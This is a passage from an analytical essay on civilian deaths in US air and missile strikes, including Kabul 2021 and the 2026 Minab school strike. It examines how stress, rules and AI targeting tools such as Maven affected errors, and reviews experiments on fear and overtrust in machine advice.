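Kunduz is the case that automation could most easily have prevented, without anything we would now call AI. A program at Bagram could have compared the target's coordinates with the no-strike list and sounded an alarm. Arkin's ethical governor would also have blocked the shot if it had the list. It would have worked at headquarters but not on the aircraft, which did not have the list that night because the upload had failed.

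The crew had just watched the targeting system point to an empty field, which was plainly wrong, so they had some reason to ignore it when it was right. On the Vincennes, too, people had the correct reading available but had settled on another one. Better data does not protect civilians if the crew no longer believes it. If the software can stop the weapon, the crew's disbelief matters less, but they also can't overrule the software when it points to a field.

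### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where the US was running its evacuation. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August American drone crews picked out a white Corolla near a building they associated with the Islamic State and followed it for about eight hours.

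The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts to work, collected a laptop and filled containers with water to take home. The people watching him took the passengers for accomplices, the laptop bag for the kind the airport bomber had used, and the water for explosives. They fired when he pulled into his courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children, a toll Lawfare also gives. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after reporters traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

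Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the attack. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and found no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody. Said recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

The killings at the airport put everyone under pressure, and fear of a second bomb surely made it harder to wait. But the drone crews were safe, and their error grew over a whole working day in which they could have asked at any moment what an innocent man would look like from above. They had too much video. Each new scene was ambiguous, and they used the earlier scenes to interpret it.

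Lewis and Ilachinski propose several kinds of software that would warn a crew before a strike, and we can check them against the Kabul strike. An alarm for a lost track would not have sounded, because the crews followed the same Corolla all day, although it was the wrong car from the beginning. Software that recognises a red cross or a similar emblem would have found nothing on a private car. An alarm for people entering the target area might have helped. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought that viewers had to be looking for a child to notice. A program could have checked every frame for children while the people concentrated on the car.

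Such a warning might have made the crew wait, and the children might have survived. But the crew would still have believed that Ahmadi had a bomb in his car, and they might have killed him a little later on an emptier street.

Saving him would have required a program that tested the interpretation itself, for example by reporting how many other white Corollas had stopped at similar places that morning. A program could just as easily have scored the car for its colour, route, passengers and cargo, then added up the points. It would have produced the crew's conclusion sooner and with a number attached. The signs were not independent, since the water containers looked sinister only because of the car's supposed origin. Scoring them separately would have counted the same suspicion more than once and built the crew's confirmation bias into the total.

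### Minab, 2026: how a school stayed on the target list

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab happened on the first morning of the American and Israeli war with Iran. It is the only one of these attacks by a force that was using AI widely to select targets, and much of the argument about automation now depends on it.

The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to date the fence between the school and the Revolutionary Guards' naval base to between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was marked out, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and notes that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

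Missiles hit the school on 28 February, perhaps an hour or two into the war. The provincial governor put the attack at around 10.45, but Abdollah Karyanipak, a father, told the Post he arrived at about 11.20, after the school had rung to ask parents to fetch their children. He was waiting at the front door when the first missile struck. Two more explosions followed within about ten seconds, and he lost his sons, aged seven and eight. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to coordinates planners load in advance, so nobody had to look at the schoolyard just before the attack, as the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul had watched their targets. Live video would probably have shown parents arriving.

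In March, the Times reported that the preliminary American inquiry had traced the error to the outdated label from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates. They are supposed to check old data against recent images, but it seems no one did. Other sources gave the Post slightly different accounts. One said the list described the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether the missile had missed it. The preliminary finding fits the first account better, because a wrong label would send an accurate missile to the school.

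The label stayed in place after the analyst's 2019 note, which was stored in a system with no link to the official target database. Manson (2026), in a Bloomberg report that the Russian website ИноСМИ translated in June, writes that other staff checked the same site several times in later years and never corrected the entry. At least two databases in which analysts comment on images have never fed into the official one, which dates from the 1980s and is updated by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

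The Pentagon knew that its target data could be out of date. Manson's sources said that some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years old in the mid-2010s, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, it took more than a year to update several thousand targets there. The navy base at Minab was a low priority because the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles.

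Commanders also had a warning much closer to the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military's target-development platform contained repeated alerts that the intelligence on Iran was old and needed rechecking, an account relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to two sources.

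If this is right, the software flagged the data as old and people overrode the warning. But nobody could tell from such a warning that a building had become a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, commanders could not use it to pick out Minab. They could only delay a large part of the list or ignore the alert everywhere. The 2019 note would have been much harder to ignore, because it concerned one building and recorded what had changed.

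None of these accounts mentions fear, anger or hatred. The people who kept the database were working in peacetime. Those who approved the list were in a hurry, but only because the US, which had chosen when the war would start, planned to hit as much as possible at once. The Times compares the case with a similar mistake made without AI, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military assumed that the CIA had checked.

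### How many people died at Minab

Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to nearly 200. Airwars (2026) identified victims by name from dozens of sources, linked siblings and parents by rebuilding family trees, and counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives the same death toll, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Just Security puts the toll at 165 or more. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a figure of at least 168.

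Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, as the Post noted. They later reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, the figures Cohen cites. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180 dead, and Manson gives almost 200, including 120 children.

Airwars's count is the easiest to check and, taken as a minimum, is compatible with most of the others. The state media's breakdown is doubtful. If only 14 adults died, 26 staff members cannot have died. One account also gives 168 as the total number of deaths, while another gives it as the number of children killed, so somebody may have confused the two. The number of dead children is therefore less certain than the total. Reuters (2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 pupils, which lies between the other two.

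### What Maven did, and what people suppose it did

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven, the military's AI-supported targeting platform, helped choose weapons as well as targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed publicly that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said that the tools cut hours or days of work to seconds and that people always made the final decision.

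Accounts conflict on what the software did with individual targets. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Times writes that Claude, the language model connected to Maven, does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest, and that officers created the coordinates for the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions may refer to different stages of the same process. If a program retrieves an old entry, puts it near the top of a list and displays its coordinates, it has "suggested" a target, even though a person classified the building years before.

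No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude first identified the school as a military site, and there is fairly good evidence that they did not. The building had been in American records for years, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it had not already been on a target list. Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven moved the entry up the list, or whether an officer looked at the old label and trusted it more because it appeared in a modern system.

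Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake. His sources describe software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, and he notes that even Iranian business listings mentioned the school. He is convincing about what software can do, but less convincing about how the military used it. By his own account, reviewers passed a target to the image software only after they had noticed something odd. A reviewer with an old picture and an old label had nothing odd to notice, so the target did not get the check it needed.

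The inquiry's reported view also shifted between March, when officials doubted that AI was to blame, and September, when investigators listed over-reliance on it among the causes. The two views are compatible if the first is about who mislabelled the school and the second is about why nobody checked. The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, because in the first staff assumed that the software would warn them, while in CNN's commanders ignored warnings that it gave. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if the people who saw them were not the people who relied on Maven, but the public reports don't establish either.

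Woodcock and Dorsey object that the debate has focused too narrowly on whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target. Lawfare also argues that the use of AI in the process is not the real problem. For prevention they are right, because speed can make an old mistake fatal without adding a new one. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. Updating several thousand North Korean entries had taken more than a year. Three people familiar with target vetting told the Post that older targets in Iran may not have been rechecked because of the campaign's speed and scale.

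That is still an inference about Minab. Current US doctrine makes vetting the underlying intelligence optional, the Decoder reports, and it is unclear whether Central Command did it. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. If staff did vet the school and approved it as a target, as earlier reviewers had, more time might not have saved it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism.

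*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar view from former officials nine months into the war. They said the systems had largely performed as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

It is also unclear whether Minab was the only such error. Iran's education ministry said by 7 March that the war had damaged or destroyed at least 66 schools, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). We cannot tell from this count how many were mislabelled, because it includes schools damaged by attacks on other targets. In Abyek, for example, debris from a nearby strike killed a boy in his playground.

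### The delayed inquiry

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. Cohen's sources say that two of the three usual stages of damage assessment were complete within a week. Central Command did not order the third, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the available images and intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. An American official replied that an independent investigation by a general from outside the command had replaced the third stage, because the agencies that would normally carry out that stage might share the blame.

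That general submitted his findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had still not released the report on 24 July, when Senator Kaine of Virginia (2026) wrote to ask why the school had stayed on the list and who else had to sign the report. The public learned of the September conclusions from news reports based on the investigators' findings, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning or see how much weight the investigators gave to AI.

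The delay affects safety as well as accountability. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, according to Cohen's sources, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used it to avoid similar errors. The operators of an automated system also need this information. If nobody tells them that a label was wrong, they cannot correct the database, and any model that learns from past strikes will be trained on a record that lists the school as a base the US successfully hit.

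### The five cases compared

| Case | Mechanism | Stress or emotion | Failure of information | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Misassociation of a military signal, then misperception of an airliner as an attacking jet | High: a gun battle and under four minutes to decide | Missed timetable entry, poor altitude display | A clear altitude trend might have prevented it. A machine with crude rules might still have fired |
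| Uruzgan, 2010 | Misperception of travellers as fighters | Crew safe but eager, troops on the ground expecting attack | Reports of children weakened as people passed them on | Could support the doubters or supply more "possible rifles" |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Misassociation of a target's description with a hospital | Considerable: fatigue and a missile scare | No-strike list not loaded, match missed at headquarters | A simple check of coordinates would probably have stopped it |
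| Kabul, 2021 | Misassociation of a warning with the wrong car, then misperception of its driver | Pressure after the airport bombing, drone crews safe | Ambiguous video read as proof | An alert for children might have delayed the strike. Scoring suspicious signs could have hastened it |
| Minab, 2026 | An old military label left on a school, close to misassociation | No sign of fear or anger, but institutional haste | Unconnected databases, bypassed warnings | Comparing images or public listings could have caught it. Faster targeting left less time to check |

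## Whether harm fell when fear was removed, rules changed or AI arrived

To learn whether calmer crews, stricter rules or better software would reduce civilian deaths over a whole campaign, we have to compare many attacks made under different conditions. Studying one attack can show only how an error happened. Nobody has run a controlled experiment, but US forces have sometimes changed their aircraft, rules or software in the middle of a war, and analysts have compared the results.

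The most useful measure is the harm rate, which Lewis and Ilachinski define as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the number of all strikes. The death toll also depends on how often a force attacks:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

A force can therefore become more careful and still kill more people. Lewis and Ilachinski add that the harm rate depends on the surroundings, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians, so a higher rate does not prove a force has become careless. These figures also combine accidents, lawful collateral damage and any crimes, so they cannot show whether war crimes became rarer.

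### Drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan

Arkin's argument implies that drone crews, who are in no physical danger, should harm civilians less often than pilots do. Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst who did much of the research on casualties in Afghanistan, found the opposite in air attacks there between mid-2010 and mid-2011. His full study is classified, but the geographer Derek Gregory quotes the opening of its summary in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). Drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely to result in civilian casualties per engagement", but they caused about as many casualties "per incident" as manned aircraft.

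An engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Lewis explained the difference to Gregory after the Pentagon would not, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Suppose manned aircraft harm civilians in 1 out of 100 attacks and drones in 10 out of 100, and each harmful attack kills or injures four people. The toll per incident is the same, but 100 drone attacks cause 40 casualties while 100 manned attacks cause 4.

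Lewis did not find that drones caused more casualties in total. Drones accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan at the time, according to Gregory. If they also carried out that share of engagements, a tenfold harm rate would make them responsible for somewhat more than a third of incidents.

Lewis's explanation is mainly about organization and training, and has little to do with emotion. CNA blames a complicated command structure and separate groups that did not share the information they held. The drone's reputation for precision also "lulled operational forces into adopting inadequate targeting procedures". In an essay with Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, Lewis adds that drone operators and analysts had little training in how to avoid harming civilians, because more training would have taken time from missions and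 commanders wanted more of them.

Gregory suspects that emotion was involved after all. Drone crews like to say they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen, rather than 7,500 miles. He argues that hours of video draw crews into the fight and make them feel responsible for the troops they are watching over, so they tend to see any Afghan nearby as hostile. The Uruzgan crew's behaviour fits this account, but neither Gregory nor Lewis has published data showing how common this tendency was.

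The tenfold ratio is also hard to interpret because drones and manned aircraft did not carry out the same kinds of attacks. Jets may more often have bombed fighters who were already shooting at troops, while commanders may have sent drones after people whose identity was less certain. Drones can also stay overhead after a strike, so their crews may have noticed casualties that a jet pilot would have missed. Both differences would make drones look more dangerous to civilians than they were.

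Many manned aircraft attacked targets that a drone crew had found and followed, as the helicopters did in Uruzgan. This skews the comparison in the opposite direction, because an error by the drone crew then counts against the manned aircraft. To separate the effect of the aircraft from the effect of the mission, we would need the harm rate for each type of mission, and for manned strikes with and without drone video.

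The comparison is a weaker test of fear than it first appears. The Taliban had few weapons that could reach jets over Afghanistan, so the study mostly compares crews in no danger with jet pilots in little danger. It is better evidence that distance, good cameras and precise missiles are not enough to protect civilians. Lewis told Gregory that he would not expect the same ratio in other wars, but he did expect the risk factors to persist unless someone dealt with them.

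Comparisons across different wars give even larger ratios but are less reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Airstrikes Iraq and Syria Versus Drone Strikes Pakistan Yemen and Somalia* uses US government figures, according to which 473 strikes outside declared war zones from 2009 to 2015 killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants, or about 0.19 per strike. In Iraq and Syria, where manned aircraft carried out almost all the strikes, the figure was 0.009, about a twentieth as high. Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Manned Aircraft*, estimate that a drone strike was roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than a strike by manned aircraft, though they acknowledge that no wholly reliable data exist.

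Official death tolls were probably too low in Pakistan, as in the war against ISIS. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) uses outside counts that average about one civilian death per drone strike there between 2004 and 2013. If both official figures are wrong by unknown and probably different amounts, the true ratio could be almost anything. Striking one suspected militant at home is also a different task from bombing a front line.

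### Checkpoints in Iraq after mid-2005

Rule changes are a better test in one respect, because the same force fights the same enemy before and after. In Iraq, soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys had good reason to be afraid throughout. In mid-2005 senior commanders ordered troops to reduce the harm from checkpoint and convoy shootings, and units changed their tactics and procedures. The commanders acted partly because American soldiers had shot at a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena and the men who had just rescued her from kidnappers.

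Lewis and Ilachinski call the drop in casualties that followed significant but do not give a figure. CNA says the problem continued at a lower level. Lewis and Vavrichek partly credit Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who commanded US and allied ground forces in Iraq and made units study the main causes of past shootings. According to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the headquarters tracked these casualties only for certain periods, which makes it hard to measure how large the drop was or how long it lasted.

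Commanders tend to act when casualties are at their worst, and unusually high casualties often fall anyway. Iraqi drivers may also have learned to keep away from American convoys. Still, car bombs remained a threat, so it is unlikely that casualties fell because soldiers had stopped being afraid. Better procedures seem able to prevent much of the harm that frightened soldiers would otherwise cause.

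Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the army's lessons about checkpoints apparently never reached the forces in Afghanistan, and that NATO's air forces began the 2011 Libya campaign without the lessons of air strikes in Afghanistan. Automation could help, because a force can copy a software update to every unit within days, whereas each new group of soldiers needs training. Somebody would still have to decide whether a lesson applies to the new war.

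### New orders in Afghanistan after 2009

Early attempts to protect civilians in Afghanistan failed. At President Karzai's request, the international force adopted rules for approving operations in 2005. It issued an order on the use of force in 2007 and rewrote it in 2008, but incidents of civilian harm continued. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate. The new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then made civilian protection a priority.

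Units began placing snipers in advance so that troops under fire would need bombs or artillery less. Analysts spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like. One unit stopped raiding villages and instead carried out a census with local forces, which helped it find fighters hiding among the residents. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in casualties among the international troops.

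CNA thinks harm fell mainly because planners had settled more questions beforehand, which left soldiers fewer decisions to make under pressure. This partly supports Arkin, since it suggests that decisions made under pressure were more dangerous for civilians. But people still made the decisions, and the forces reduced harm by changing when they made them.

The new orders also limited air strikes in self-defence to the immediate threat, and troops needed separate approval to go on attacking once that threat had passed. Lewis and Ilachinski report that harm from air strikes fell as a result. A machine would not keep attacking out of anger, but it would still need an instruction to stop. If it were authorised to attack every fighter in the area, it would continue after the troops were safe.

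Not every cautious rule helped. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after the shots had harmed civilians in a few cases. Lewis and Ilachinski found that this led to more civilian harm overall, because soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn an approaching driver. A programmer could easily make the same mistake by banning a robot from firing any shot not aimed at a confirmed enemy. The ban would seem to protect civilians, but it would also rule out warning shots, and the robot would follow it without exception.

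Continued monitoring seems to have mattered as much as the rules. In January 2011, CNA's analysts noticed that harm rates for several types of operation were rising and told the headquarters why. Commanders made changes, and both the rates and the number of casualties fell again.

CNA helped to design the measures and then judged whether they worked, which weakens the evidence. No comparable force kept the old rules, so other changes in the war may explain part of the 20 per cent fall in civilian harm. The fall is still impressive, because the force recorded casualties more thoroughly from 2009, which should have raised the count, and tens of thousands more American troops were arriving. The orders issued before 2009 failed, which suggests that a commander's concern is not enough. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that orders worked better when they addressed the specific causes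 of casualties.

### The near-certainty rule in Pakistan

In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers' fear and commanders' rules both affected civilian harm. Their effects are easier to separate in the US drone campaign in Pakistan, because the crews were in no danger before or after the rules changed. In May 2013 President Obama announced that the US would strike outside declared war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured.

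According to Bureau of Investigative Journalism figures given by the journalist Owen Bennett-Jones, the 371 strikes before the speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians, or 1.1 to 2.6 per strike. The next 42 killed between zero and six, or at most one for every seven strikes. Fear cannot explain the difference, but much of the improvement came before the speech. Lewis and Vavrichek found that the first strikes, in the mid-2000s, were few and very often killed civilians. The share of strikes that killed civilians then fell, even as the number of strikes rose sharply, and was generally below 20 per cent from 2010.

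In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tried to separate the effect of the rule from this longer trend. They used regression discontinuity, which compares strikes shortly before a cut-off date with strikes shortly after it. If everything else was changing gradually, a sudden jump at the cut-off must come from the rule. They concluded that the rule made strikes so precise that they killed only their intended targets, and estimated from a simulation that it had prevented 320 civilian casualties.

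Their method depends on knowing when the rule took effect, which is in some doubt. Obama announced it in 2013, but Brookings' *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how* dates its introduction to between 2011 and 2013. War on the Rocks describes other improvements during the campaign, including newer drones, more analysts and linguists, and more training for operators. If the rule was introduced gradually alongside these changes, its effect would be much harder to distinguish from the trend.

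We can make a rough check with Lewis and Vavrichek's figures, which show about one civilian death for every two strikes between 2010 and 2013. At that rate, the 42 strikes after the speech would have killed about 21 civilians, rather than six at most. The rule may well have contributed to the difference, but the rate was already falling during those years. With so few strikes, commanders could also wait for easier targets. The figure of 320 is therefore less certain than the basic finding that the same kind of remote crew can cause very different amounts of harm at different times.

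### Somalia before and after Maven

The Somali case involves AI directly. In December 2017 the US military introduced Project Maven at Baledogle, an air base used by American special forces. At the time, this decision support system consisted mainly of computer vision software, which marks people, vehicles and other objects in images and video.

Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

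| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

The death toll more than tripled because there were 2.4 times as many strikes and each killed 1.3 times as many civilians on average. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes alone therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

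The increase in strikes is much better established than the increase in harm per strike. Civilians were harmed in about nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) and 32 or 33 of the 153 later ones (slightly more than one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in five. The death toll is even more sensitive to single events. One strike as deadly as the 2025 attack on the port of Ras Isa in Yemen would have doubled the later total.

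Even if the harm rate did rise, Maven may not have been the cause. Earlier in 2017 the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

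Shabibi says that Maven's aims included finding more targets and attacking them faster, so we would expect more strikes if it worked. But the looser rules would also increase strikes, and they came first. Separating the two effects would require comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The list of strikes that used Maven is classified, according to *Maven's dawn*, Airwars' version of the investigation (Shabibi, 2026). Shabibi accepts that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role from the cases outsiders know about.

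Shabibi also writes, correctly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. But Maven may still have prevented some harm. The totals could look as they do if it warned crews about some civilians while the looser rules led to more dangerous strikes. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the article gives no figures from the company that would show whether this is true.

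Somalia may also have been an unusual place to try the software. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven into military operations, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that mistakes there carried less risk for the military. A force that expects less scrutiny may take less care with or without AI, so the figures may not predict what would happen in a more closely watched war.

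The US has since carried out a record 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, after President Trump again loosened the rules (DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*). It had carried out at least 104 more in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Each year's total was higher than that of the whole two-year period before Maven arrived. US Africa Command still publishes the number of strikes, but in 2025 it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

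## Experiments on stress and on trust in machine advice

The effects of fear and of software are hard to isolate in a war because commanders change the rules, the aircraft and the missions at the same time. In a laboratory, researchers can frighten people in one test and leave them calm in the next, or give them machine advice that the researchers know to be wrong. The experiments are less realistic, because nobody dies and most participants are police officers, students, cadets or people paid to take part online. The participants' errors are honest mistakes, so the results apply to misidentification and not to war crimes.

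### Police officers and a cannon that shoots back

The closest laboratory equivalent to a frightened soldier at a checkpoint is a frightened police officer facing a suspect. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 officers films of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. The officers shot surrendering suspects more often when a cannon in the test could fire small plastic bullets at the officers than when it was switched off.

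According to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the full paper, the officers had about 15 years of service on average, and each went through 48 trials with the cannon on and 48 with it off. The cannon hit each officer five to seven times. The officers shot about 12 per cent of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and about 18 per cent with it on.

Fear raised the number of wrong shootings by about half. Removing the threat would have prevented only a third of the wrong shootings made under threat, because 12 of every 18 would have happened anyway. Officers in the calm version still had to decide in about half a second, and time pressure probably explains many of the remaining mistakes.

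Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, and fear hardly changed where they looked, so the wrong shots do not seem to have come from looking in the wrong place. Those shots also came about 100 milliseconds sooner than the correct ones, too soon for the officers to have seen a gun and reacted to it. Nieuwenhuys and his co-authors concluded that anxious officers acted on what they expected to see. This resembles the scenario fulfilment on the Vincennes, though it happened within half a second.

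*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) reports a related experiment in which officers faced an approaching knife attacker. Under high threat, they fired earlier. They judged the attacker's distance no differently but treated it as more dangerous. This fits the evidence from Iraqi checkpoints, where soldiers who fired at cars from farther away than self-defence required may have done the same.

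Shooting early can be rational for someone who can be killed. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a 2022 study of police cadets with almost the same title as the cannon experiment, cites a test in which suspects needed 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers already aiming at them needed 380 milliseconds to fire back. An officer who waits to see the gun come up may therefore fire second. This supports Arkin's point about self-protection, because a robot can wait and risk being shot.

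But people can also learn to handle the danger better. The same study cites evidence that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold fire until an attack began. It also found that training cadets where to look improved their decisions in live-fire scenarios. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that correct decisions were associated with precise attention to the suspect. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect increased the share of time they looked at the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent.

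In *Training with anxiety* (Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans, 2011), 27 officers practised shooting at an opponent, who shot back at some of them with coloured soap cartridges. Afterwards, anxiety no longer reduced the accuracy of those who had trained under fire. The experiment measured whether officers hit the opponent but didn't test whether they chose the right person to shoot, so it shows only that training can offset some effects of fear. Even so, it is fairer to compare a robot with a well-trained soldier than with a panicking one.

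### Soldiers waiting for an electric shock

The evidence from soldiers is less favourable to Arkin. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a 2024 study, asked military personnel to tell friends from enemies while under threat of an electric shock. They decided sooner and with less confidence than when they were safe from shocks, but no less accurately. Their accuracy may have held up because a possible shock is less frightening than a cannon pointed at one's legs.

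Unclear targets mattered more. When participants could not see the targets well, they became readier to shoot, and they hit more enemies but also more friends. Researchers distinguish this readiness, or bias, from sensitivity, the ability to tell friend from foe. They usually measure sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of enemies that a person shoots, the false-alarm rate is the share of friends that he shoots, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If d′ stays the same, a shooter can spare more friends only by letting more enemies go.

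Whoever sets a recognition program's threshold for classifying a person as an enemy has to make the same choice. A clearer picture would help calm people, frightened people and machines.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Software often replaces only part of a soldier's judgement, so someone still has to decide whether to trust its output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is their tendency to reject it when they should trust it.

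The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants that they were flying armed drones over places that held either enemies or civilians, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so refusing to shoot anybody would lead to civilian deaths too.

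Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed up for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for allied civilians.
2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It did so at random, and disagreed in half of the rounds.
4. The participant answered again, then fired a missile or withdrew.

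| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed after disagreement | 62% | 67% |

The online participants' initial answers were right 65 per cent of the time, so a robot that contradicted them at random was wrong 65 per cent of the time. Following the robot in those rounds was therefore less accurate than tossing a coin. The loss in accuracy applies only to the rounds with disagreement. Over all rounds, accuracy fell by about half as much, by 9 points among the students and 12 online.

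People became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, though its agreement was also worthless. A targeting system could do similar harm without changing a crew's mind, by making them more confident in a mistake, as each new scene did for the crews watching the white Corolla in Kabul.

A plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box got people to change 65 per cent of their answers, and robots with faces and gestures had little more influence. Participants' own uncertainty and their opinion of the robot's intelligence mattered more. People who reversed their answers had started out less confident than those who kept them. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so some reluctance to kill remained.

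The participants may have had good reason to defer to the robot. They knew they were unsure, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned whether the robot had been right. Deferring to a better-informed adviser is sensible in that situation, and they believed they had one. The robot did tell them that it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues argue that its constant disagreement should have made people suspicious. But the experiments did not include a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have deferred as often to a confident colleague.

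### Identifying aircraft, with and without military training

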